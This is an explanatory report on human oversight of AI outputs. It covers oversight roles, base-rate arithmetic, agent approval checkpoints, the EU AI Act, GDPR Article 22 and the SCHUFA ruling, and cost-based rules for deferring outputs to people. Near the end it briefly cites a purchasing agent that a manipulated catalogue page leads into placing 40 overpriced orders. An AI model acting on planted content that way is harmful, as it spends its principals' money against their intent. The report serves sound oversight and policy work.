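# Human review of AI outputs: when it is needed, when it works and how it is taught

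## What it means for a person to interpret an AI output

In human review of AI outputs, a person, called the reviewer, examines what an AI system has produced and decides what to do with it. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan on which software has marked a suspicious region, a caseworker opens a benefit claim that an algorithm has scored as doubtful, or a programmer reads a change that a coding assistant has prepared for a company's database. The reviewer can accept the output, change it, reject it or escalate it to someone with more knowledge or authority. A decision to depart from the output is called an override.

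Regulators tend to discuss the practice as part of human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes oversight as active supervision by people who assess a system's outputs and, where necessary, override, suspend or disregard them. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design and should stay out of service until someone has dealt with the risks.

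### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must act on an AI output before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop, or "off" it in some texts, when the system decides and acts with no human review.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of a company that screens job applicants by algorithm. The software scans each résumé for certain terms and each video interview for traits such as perseverance, then rejects whoever falls short. If nobody looks at the results, humans are off the loop. If a recruiter must confirm every rejection before the letter goes out, the recruiter is in the loop. If the letters go out automatically while the recruiter watches a list and can stop one, the recruiter is on the loop.

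People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently, which causes confusion. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a one-page graphic from the American Medical Informatics Association, a US professional society for specialists in health information systems, draws much the same distinctions. Crootof and her co-authors, who are law professors, count anyone involved in a particular decision as in the loop, including some people whom others would place on it. In *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a European Commission expert group, "on the loop" covers intervention during the system's design as well as monitoring of its operation. The online guide *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats this wording. Two organisations can therefore both report a human in the loop and mean different things. A practical test is whether the output takes effect if the person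 does nothing. If it does, the person is on the loop, and if it waits for them, they are in the loop.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. If the task is only moving the car to a requested floor, no human has been in the loop since elevators stopped having operators, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop.

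A person can fit any of these labels without being useful. Crootof and her co-authors deliberately include people who only rubber-stamp outputs, because laws often place people in that position. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) observes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, whatever the operator's formal role.

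### One output or the whole system

Reviewing a single output is a different job from overseeing a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. In what the paper calls real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report before it does harm. In systemic oversight, someone monitors many cases for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance, and has the model retrained or the workflow changed. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, for instance when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining.

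These are roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist who overrides a false alarm and also reports that false alarms are accumulating has done both real-time and systemic work. But the two tasks need different information. The radiologist may recognise from a single scan that a highlighted region is harmless, but can't tell from that scan whether the tool has begun to miss more bleeds than it did last year.

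The wider view also includes people who never see a case, such as the engineers who choose the training data and confidence thresholds and the managers who decide whether staff must use the tool. Crootof and her co-authors warn that focusing on the person who makes the final decision draws attention away from these people, although a reviewer can only do what the system and the organisation allow.

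### Four questions about an output

Interpreting an output involves more than checking a calculation, which the reviewer usually could not repeat anyway. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which EDPS quotes, that an operator cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable. To make that judgment, the reviewer asks what the claim is, how reliable it is for this case, what information the system did not have, and what action should follow.

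Working out exactly what an AI output means often takes effort. A label of "high risk", for example, doesn't specify which event is predicted, over what period, or which group the person is being compared with. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R, first developed for the police, to assess the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. EDPS reports that judges and officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions, and that some followed the recommendations uncritically.

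A reviewer needs to judge how reliable a system is on the case at hand, which may differ from how reliable it is on average. Some systems display a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the output is to be correct. The score helps only if someone has checked it against actual results and found that outputs marked 90% are right about nine times in ten. The reviewer also needs to know whether the case resembles those the system was trained on. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, gave unsafe or incorrect advice in a number of cases. According to the EDPS, its errors were especially concerning for rare cancers and unusual patients, for which it had been inadequately trained.

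A person can add most by considering information the system did not have. EDPS gives the example of software that decides eligibility for welfare when a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income, or when the claimant's hardship appears in no document. A caseworker can telephone the claimant. In medicine, *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) assigns this work to the provider in the room, who "presumably knows the patient" and the local setting. Not every reviewer has that knowledge, and one who sees only the data the system used can add much less.

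How a person acts on an AI output depends on the consequences of each action as well as on probability. A 15% chance of disease may justify a cheap repeat test but not surgery. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. The patient comes to harm if the tool was right. The burden on the doctor therefore differs between the two choices before anyone knows which is correct.

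Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether the relevant cues are available, whether the reviewer notices them and whether the reviewer interprets them correctly. A reviewer can fail at any of these steps, and better training will not help when the missing cue is in another computer system.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information contradicts it. *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in The Lancet, attributes automation bias among clinicians to both structural and cognitive pressures.

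### What a flag is worth

A simple calculation shows why the reliability of a tool differs from the reliability of one of its flags. Two figures usually describe a test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. For example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity might be applied to 10,000 people, first where the prevalence (the share who have the condition) is 1% and then where it is 10%.

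| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, with the condition | 90 | 900 |
| Flagged, without the condition | 495 | 450 |
| All people flagged | 585 | 1,350 |
| Share of flagged people who have the condition | 15% | 67% |
| People with the condition whom the tool misses | 10 | 100 |

At 1% prevalence there are 9,900 healthy people, and 5% of them make 495 false alarms, which swamp the 90 correct flags. At 10% prevalence the same tool, with the same settings, produces flags that are right two times in three. The general formula for the share of flags that are correct is:

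(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A supplier could truthfully advertise the tool as about 95% accurate in the 1% population, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate. A missing flag is also less reassuring at 10% prevalence, where about one unflagged person in 87 has the condition, compared with about one in 940 at 1%.

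The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. If 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent and a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity, about 85% of the claimants it flags are honest. A caseworker who reads the flag as "95% likely to be fraud" has misread it badly, even if the software has no fault.

When interpreting a result for one person, the relevant prevalence is that among similar people. A patient referred because of symptoms starts from a higher probability of disease than someone who came for routine screening, so the same flag means disease is more likely. Sensitivity and specificity can also shift between populations, for example when early disease is harder to detect, so figures from one clinic may not hold in another. If the system has already used the symptoms as an input, a reviewer who raises the probability again because of them counts the same evidence twice, which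 is one reason reviewers need to know what inputs the system had.

### Scores, drafts and proposed actions

The four questions apply to any output, but how a reviewer checks it depends on its form. A risk score reduces a case to a number or a category. A single outcome seldom proves the score wrong. If a person with a 15% risk stays healthy, the score may still have been sound. The reviewer therefore checks whether the score fits the person, by asking which group it describes, where the cut-off lies and which facts of the case it leaves out. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the category, but according to EDPS, the form in which they received the outputs made it hard to judge whether a category was accurate or relevant for the individual.

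A drafted text, such as a letter, a summary or a clinical note, contains many claims and usually no number to show which are doubtful. To check it, the reviewer has to compare its statements with the source conversation or file and look for omissions, which are hard to notice in fluent prose. Some doctors now use AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. *The doctor's blind spot*, an essay on Substack, reports a pilot at UC Davis in which about 95% of the generated notes were free from significant errors, and a 2026 evaluation that rated scribes' notes below human-written ones on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Both are second-hand accounts and concern particular tools. If 5% of notes contain significant errors, a doctor who signs 20 plausible-looking notes a day would meet about one such note daily.

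An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, such as searching files, updating a database or making a payment. When it proposes an action, the reviewer has to judge what that action would change before it happens. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, points to three features that matter for this judgement: which systems the agent can reach, whether it can alter data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse the action. The reviewer also has to check the plan, because the agent may have misread the user's intent several steps earlier and, for example, prepared a valid payment to a supplier the user did not mean to pay.

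IMDA's framework lists four degrees of human involvement with agents, from most to least. In the first, a person approves every action. In the second, the person and agent collaborate, with the agent needing approval at significant steps and the person able to pause it or take over at any time. In the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. In the fourth, a person observes the agent and may audit its actions afterwards. This person is on the loop only if they can still stop the agent, which someone reading the log a week later cannot do. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so it recommends human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

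### AMIA's four loops

"The loop" is too small a unit of analysis if the reviewer's judgment depends on how the tool was built, where the organisation uses it and what happened in earlier cases. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* (2026) covers AI in clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians or patients information for a particular decision about care. It calls human-in-the-loop a widely endorsed but poorly defined concept and divides it into four.

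In the design loop, clinicians and patients help design the tool and refine it through continuing feedback. The clinical loop covers the point of care, including who prompts the tool, who receives and interprets the output, how the output appears, and whether the clinician accepts, modifies or overrides it. In the governance loop, people decide which tools an organisation deploys and where, who approves them, what evidence is needed and which trade-offs are acceptable. In the learning loop, which begins after deployment, people monitor performance, detect drift, audit accuracy and equity, manage updates and answer for the model when it changes. AMIA credits the governance and learning loops to a 2026 article in the journal NEJM AI.

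For a thyroid tool like the one above, the endocrinologist with the ultrasound probe is part of the clinical loop. Doctors who tell the developer that a warning is useless without a probability are part of the design loop. A hospital committee that restricts the tool to referred patients is part of the governance loop, and someone who compares a year of the tool's flags with the biopsy results is part of the learning loop.

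AMIA's case against relying on clinicians to check outputs is mainly about what clinicians can know. A consultation provides limited information, and doctors are trained in medicine, not computation, yet they are expected to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it. Some tools also keep learning after deployment, so experience with last year's version may mislead. The prevalence example supports the argument, because a clinician can't tell from a single flag whether such flags are right 15% or 67% of the time. Somebody has to count outcomes across many patients and show the reviewer the result.

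AMIA's position is in some tension with its own observation that tools mediated by a clinician are generally seen as lower risk than autonomous ones. That lower risk depends on how well the clinician checks the output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further and argue that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. AMIA does not want the clinician removed, however. Its policy forum page, *Human Judgment in the Age of Clinical AI*, describes "contextual judgment under uncertainty" as health care's primary safety mechanism. AMIA proposes the four loops as a way to divide up the work, but offers no trial showing that hospitals that adopt them catch more errors.

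The division should carry over to other sectors, since a bank or a welfare office also has designers, approvers, caseworkers and people who monitor results. But dividing oversight can also diffuse responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system with two formally designated overseers.

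## Why a person is put there and when the law requires it

An organisation that has divided up oversight still has to decide what the reviewer should achieve. Organisations use reviewers for at least six purposes, and an arrangement that serves one may do nothing for another. An invented benefits decision illustrates all six. A welfare office pays housing support to people who earn less than €800 a month. Its software takes a claimant's income of €12,000 over the past year from tax records, divides it by twelve to get €1,000 a month, and recommends refusal. In fact the claimant earned €3,000 a month in a four-month seasonal job that ended eight months ago, and has earned nothing since. A caseworker has to confirm the refusal before the letter goes out.

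### What the reviewer is for

Most organisations want the reviewer to catch errors. Here the error is comparing an annual average with a monthly limit. To catch it, the caseworker has to see how the software arrived at €1,000, know that the limit is monthly and have time to compare the two. The office can check whether this works by measuring the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that they change. It needs both because a caseworker who reversed every refusal would catch every wrongful one but also pay everyone who was ineligible.

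Sometimes the software works as intended but lacks a fact. If the claimant lost the job last week, no tax record would show it yet. A caseworker can supply the missing fact only with a way to get information from outside the system, such as a telephone or permission to accept a letter from the former employer. If caseworkers are supplying such facts, the reasons they record for overrides will include information the software did not have, and later records should mostly confirm it.

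Other questions can't be answered from any record. If a claimant sent the form two weeks late because a parent was dying, and the rules accept late claims for "good cause", someone has to decide whether that reason counts. EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight points out that such judgements take longer than factual checks. In its example, an operator can quickly confirm that a picture shows a person driving, but needs more time to judge whether it shows an offence. The caseworker also needs discretion under the rules and an understanding of what the rule is for. A catch rate is the wrong measure here because there is no agreed correct answer. The office could instead give the same file to several caseworkers and compare their decisions and written reasons.

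A reviewer may also be there to take responsibility for the decision. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture argued on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that someone who applies for a loan should be able to trust that a person helped make the decision and is accountable for it. The caseworker is responsible only in name unless they understand the grounds for the refusal and can withhold their signature without being punished. After a wrongful refusal, the office should be able to show that the caseworker had a real choice. It should also examine who approved the averaging rule.

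A caseworker can check a file thoroughly without ever speaking to the claimant, so giving the claimant a hearing is a separate job. The claimant has to be able to reach a person, explain their side and have that person reconsider the result. The office can measure how many refused claimants get such a hearing, how long they wait and how often the decision changes. If it almost never changes, either the refusals were sound or the hearing is a formality, and the office would have to re-examine some of the upheld refusals to find out which. The hearing also has to come soon enough to help. EDPS notes that when a system wrongly picks someone out for arrest, a later human assessment may free the person but can't undo the arrest. A hearing three months after a refusal is similarly of little use to a claimant who has already lost their home.

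Even a successful appeal leaves the averaging rule in place for the next seasonal worker. For corrections to improve the system, the caseworker needs somewhere to record what was wrong, and someone with the power to change the software has to read it and change the calculation so that the same mistake becomes rarer. Corrections can also make the tool worse if the provider retrains it on caseworkers' mistaken overrides, because it then learns those mistakes.

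These purposes compete for the reviewer's time. An office that allows two minutes a file may catch arithmetical errors, but its caseworkers won't have time to telephone anyone. Speed took priority in Robodebt, the system that Australia used between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. It compared tax data with the income recipients had reported and issued debt notices over the discrepancies. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

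### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. One group, in Annex III, consists of systems for sensitive uses. These include employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential private and public services, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. The benefits tool falls into the last of these categories. Another group, under Annex I, consists of AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

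The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

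| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | The provider discloses that the tool averages annual income, and staff can see a sudden rise in refusals |
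| (b) | Remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically (automation bias) | Staff know that a recommendation to refuse may stop them looking for evidence in the claimant's favour |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available | The screen shows €12,000 ÷ 12 = €1,000, with the months in which the claimant earned the money |
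| (d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The caseworker can approve the claim or assess it by hand |
| (e) | Intervene in the operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | A supervisor can stop all refusals, while existing payments continue and new claims wait for a person |

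Item (c) is the most relevant to this report. It requires the provider to make it possible to interpret the output correctly, and a bare label such as "ineligible: income" would not make that possible in this claimant's case. It doesn't guarantee that a particular caseworker will interpret the output correctly, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Item (b) covers only awareness of automation bias, and people can know about the bias and still be subject to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that authorities will struggle to enforce a duty of awareness. In the benefits office, the context would include how many files a manager expects each caseworker to finish in a day, which the provider does not control.

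Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

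Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The four terms cover different failures. A caseworker may have training in the software but lack the competence in benefits law to spot a wrongful refusal. Authority was missing in 2020, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In the Polish job centres described earlier, advisers had formal authority but little support. Their workloads were excessive, guidance on overrides was unclear, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

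Several other duties in Article 26 relate to the purposes of review. Deployers must monitor the system, inform the provider where relevant, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. This gives corrections a way to reach the provider. Deployers must also keep any system logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people about the system's use. A claimant who knows about it has a reason to ask for a hearing, but Article 26 doesn't itself provide for a hearing.

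Victoria McClune complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. The Act leaves the deployer to choose the person and organise the work. More detail should come from technical standards and from the guidelines that the Commission must issue on both articles. The legal scholar Johann Laux said on the Oxford podcast that an international standard on human oversight was not near completion. He also warned against a checklist approach, in which a company hands the overseer two sheets of paper and records that it has instructed them. The company would have to test the person afterwards to know whether the instructions worked.

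### When the duties start

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July. The stated reasons include delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities. The dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for Annex III systems, such as those for recruitment, credit or benefits.
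- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices.

Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the welfare office bought its tool in 2026 and never changed it significantly, it would have until then. A private bank with an equally old and unchanged credit tool might never have to comply. The Article 4 duty to support staff's AI literacy already applies.

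### The right not to face a purely automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies today, gives rights to the people affected by automated decisions. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan. Refusing someone housing support clearly has such an effect, so for the benefits office the dispute will be about whether the decision was based solely on automated processing.

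Ireland's data protection regulator, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) requires it to offer the person at least human intervention, a chance to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. A bank might rely on the contract exception, while a welfare office would more probably rely on a law, whose safeguards may include a right to human intervention.

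In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what counts as the "decision" when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The case is known as SCHUFA, after a German credit information agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would make their payments and gave the scores to banks. It could argue that only the bank decided whether to grant a loan, and the bank could argue that its decision was not purely automated because its staff were involved.

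The court rejected that division. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court saw a risk that companies could get round Article 22 if the score counted only as a preparatory step, leaving a gap in people's protection. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

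MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the German court without banning credit scoring. The German court had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal, whether an exception applied and, if so, whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's conditions. An organisation therefore can't show that a score didn't play a determining role just by pointing to the last person in the process. It has to know how often the final decision departs from the score, and why.

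The UK adopted a similar idea in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions. Under Article 22A, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated when no person had "meaningful" involvement in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Article 22A doesn't list what makes involvement meaningful, so an organisation that relies on such involvement would be wise to keep evidence of what reviewers looked at, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software.

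### How a nominal reviewer can remove protection

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions made without human involvement, so adding a human can remove that protection. Anshu Ankolekar describes this paradox in medicine in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (2026). Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician usually remains the formal decision-maker. Oversight meant to protect patients may therefore weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

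If the clinician examines the case, the patient loses a legal right but gets a real review, which may be a fair exchange. If the clinician signs without examining it, the patient has neither the right nor the review. How far the law prevents this depends on the arrangement, as four versions of the benefits decision show.

| Arrangement | Does anyone review the claim? | Position in data protection law |
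|---|---|---|
| The software refuses and sends the letter | No | Solely automated, in both the EU and the UK |
| A caseworker confirms every refusal without examining it | In name only | UK: still solely automated, because the involvement is not meaningful. EU: the wording leaves room for dispute, but the reasoning in SCHUFA favours the claimant |
| A caseworker examines the file and can approve the claim | Yes | Generally not solely automated |
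| An outside agency scores the claimant and the office draws strongly on the score | Depends on the office | The EU court's reasoning suggests that the scoring is itself an automated decision |

The second arrangement is the dangerous one. The Irish regulator describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", and an office could claim that one click counts as intervention. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another. Applying it to a caseworker and software in the same office is an inference, but a natural one, because the risk of circumvention is the same.

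Such cases can be hard to recognise from outside. From 2017, police in Durham, in the north-east of England, used a tool called HART that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. Officers would also agree often with a tool that was usually right, so frequent agreement does not prove rubber-stamping. Their review was rubber-stamping only if they would have missed the tool's errors.

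Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to apply effective oversight accordingly. The EDPS says explicitly that this is practical advice, not legal interpretation. The problem is smaller under the AI Act, because Article 26 also covers systems that only assist in decisions. An office that adds a caseworker therefore still has to inform the claimant.

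### Objections to relying on a reviewer

Even a reviewer who satisfies the law may protect the organisation more than the claimant. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. People first blamed the pilots and only later understood that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. In the benefits office, the wrongful refusal carries the caseworker's name, and the file doesn't mention the person who chose the averaging rule.

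The risk of blame also affects how people review. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that an endocrinologist who overrides an AI's cancer warning risks liability for a delayed diagnosis if the warning is correct. A doctor may order an unnecessary biopsy to avoid that risk.

But operators are sometimes at fault. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television programme. Investigators found that this kept the driver from acting in time, and that Uber's system did not adequately ensure that drivers paid attention. The best reply to Elish is that responsibility should follow control. Removing the reviewer would not make the designers answerable and could leave the claimant with nobody to question. But before an organisation holds a caseworker responsible, it should have to show that the caseworker had the information, time and authority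 to decide otherwise. Article 26(2) helps by requiring that reviewers have authority and support, although it doesn't settle who is liable when something goes wrong.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to the requirement itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms. A government can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who checks it. Laux mentions empirical studies in which people trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop, but that trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

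EDPS reports that the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology assumed oncologists would catch its bad recommendations, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them. EDPS adds that relying on human checks can lead organisations to neglect testing and delay improvements.

One reply is that a government that dropped the reviewer might well keep the tool, leaving claimants without even an imperfect check. Article 14(2) of the AI Act also directs oversight in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so the Act doesn't treat oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Green's proposal is compatible with this, since an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before going ahead. The objection is strongest where the defect is known and repeated. If the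 averaging rule routinely refuses seasonal workers wrongly, the office should correct the rule, even with a caseworker in place.

Some harms are invisible to any single reviewer, however competent. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) gives three reasons why human-in-the-loop oversight fails in health care. AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly, and oversight built around one neutral reviewer misses "intersectional" harms, which fall on people with a particular combination of characteristics. A caseworker who sees 20 unrelated files a day would have trouble noticing that the tool mostly refuses, say, migrant women in seasonal work.

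Abulibdeh and her co-authors want to move responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give affected communities the authority to suspend harmful systems. They also want AI to be one contributor among several to clinical deliberation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a related conclusion by the legal scholar Nicholson Price, that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on individual clinicians and that policymakers should reduce clinicians' role.

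Another option is to keep the reviewer and improve the conditions they work under. In *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that human judgement can be an effective safeguard if reviewers know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. They want organisations to build in these conditions from procurement onwards instead of relying on individual vigilance. This would do more to ease clinicians' constraints than to detect patterns across many cases, which more time per patient would not reveal.

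Opinion is also divided about human review in poorer countries. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that where clinicians have very many patients, oversight that depends on a person always being available is unrealistic and may add risk. People interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* called human review essential in the same settings, because models are often trained on data from rich countries and local experts can recognise when a prediction doesn't fit. The interviews are evidence that practitioners see a need for local review, but they don't measure whether overworked staff can provide it. Both views may be correct, in which case a clinic with few experts has to reserve their attention for the outputs where it matters most.

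## Choosing which outputs go to a person

Most organisations lack the staff to examine every AI output properly, so they need a rule for deferral. Deferral means passing a case from the AI system to a person under conditions set in advance. A sensible rule compares the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, an error that nobody catches costs L, the reviewer catches a share s of errors, and a review costs c. On average, a review then prevents a loss of p × s × L, so it pays when

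p × s × L > c, which is the same as p > c ÷ (s × L).

For example, a company uses AI to read supplier invoices. A review takes €5 of staff time, an uncaught error costs €500, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. The company should review any invoice whose chance of error is above 5 ÷ (0.6 × 500), or about 1.7%, and release the rest. If reviewers caught every error, this threshold would fall to 1%. If they caught only a tenth, it would rise to 10%, because most errors would get through review.

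With a perfect reviewer, an output is worth reviewing when its chance of error is above c ÷ L, the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes this as the standard cost-loss model. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, uses a version that counts all the errors left after review, including those the reviewer introduces by changing correct outputs. If c ÷ L is 1% and 2% of reviewed invoices still contain an error, an invoice is worth reviewing only when its chance of error is above 3%.

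Lonkar's main conclusion is that no single threshold suits every output. A wrong total on an invoice may cost €500, but a wrong telephone number might cost only €8. Even if the telephone number were certain to be wrong, reviewing it would save only 0.6 × €8 = €4.80, which is less than the review costs.

The choice should also depend on how much each kind of error costs. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a system that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River in the north-western United States is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assumed that, compared with a review, missing a warm day costs 100 times as much and a false alarm costs three times as much. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction should go to a person when its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction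 only when it exceeds 33%.

Reviews also vary in how much work they take. Checking a date against a scanned invoice takes seconds, while checking a legal opinion may mean redoing the research. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that a tool can be worth using even with full review if checking takes much less work than producing the output, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

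The formula treats each error as a separate event, which can be badly wrong for agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that reads a manipulated catalogue page and places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review. In the paper's model, the harm from each unreviewed action grows as people review fewer actions. If that harm starts at 80% of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy under the simple formula is to review nothing. But if the harm rises to two and a half times its starting level when nobody reviews anything, the cheapest policy is to review about 92% of actions. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how fast errors spread in a real deployment.

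L is often the hardest number to choose. If a welfare office wrongly refuses a claim, most of the loss falls on the claimant. An office that counts only its own costs, such as handling the appeal, will set L too low and review too few outputs.

### Calibration, rejection and learning to defer

In practice, p usually comes from the system's confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs with that score are correct. To check this, staff take outputs whose correct answers they know, group them by score and count the errors in each group.

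Suppose the invoice tool marks 1,000 invoices as 99% certain, but 50 of them are wrong. The company releases them all without review because the stated error rate of 1% is below the 1.7% threshold. At the true rate of 5%, each review would have cost €5 and prevented an average loss of €15, so reviewing all 1,000 invoices would have saved the company a net €10,000.

A score can rank outputs correctly and still be badly calibrated. A company using such a score could pick out the 100 riskiest invoices but couldn't tell whether to review 100 or 500. Developers can often correct this by adjusting the scores to match the error rates they observe.

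The score must also apply to whatever the company is deciding about. Lonkar warns that well-calibrated scores for each piece of text do not automatically give a calibrated score for the document. If an invoice has 20 fields, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole invoice has only an 82% chance of being right.

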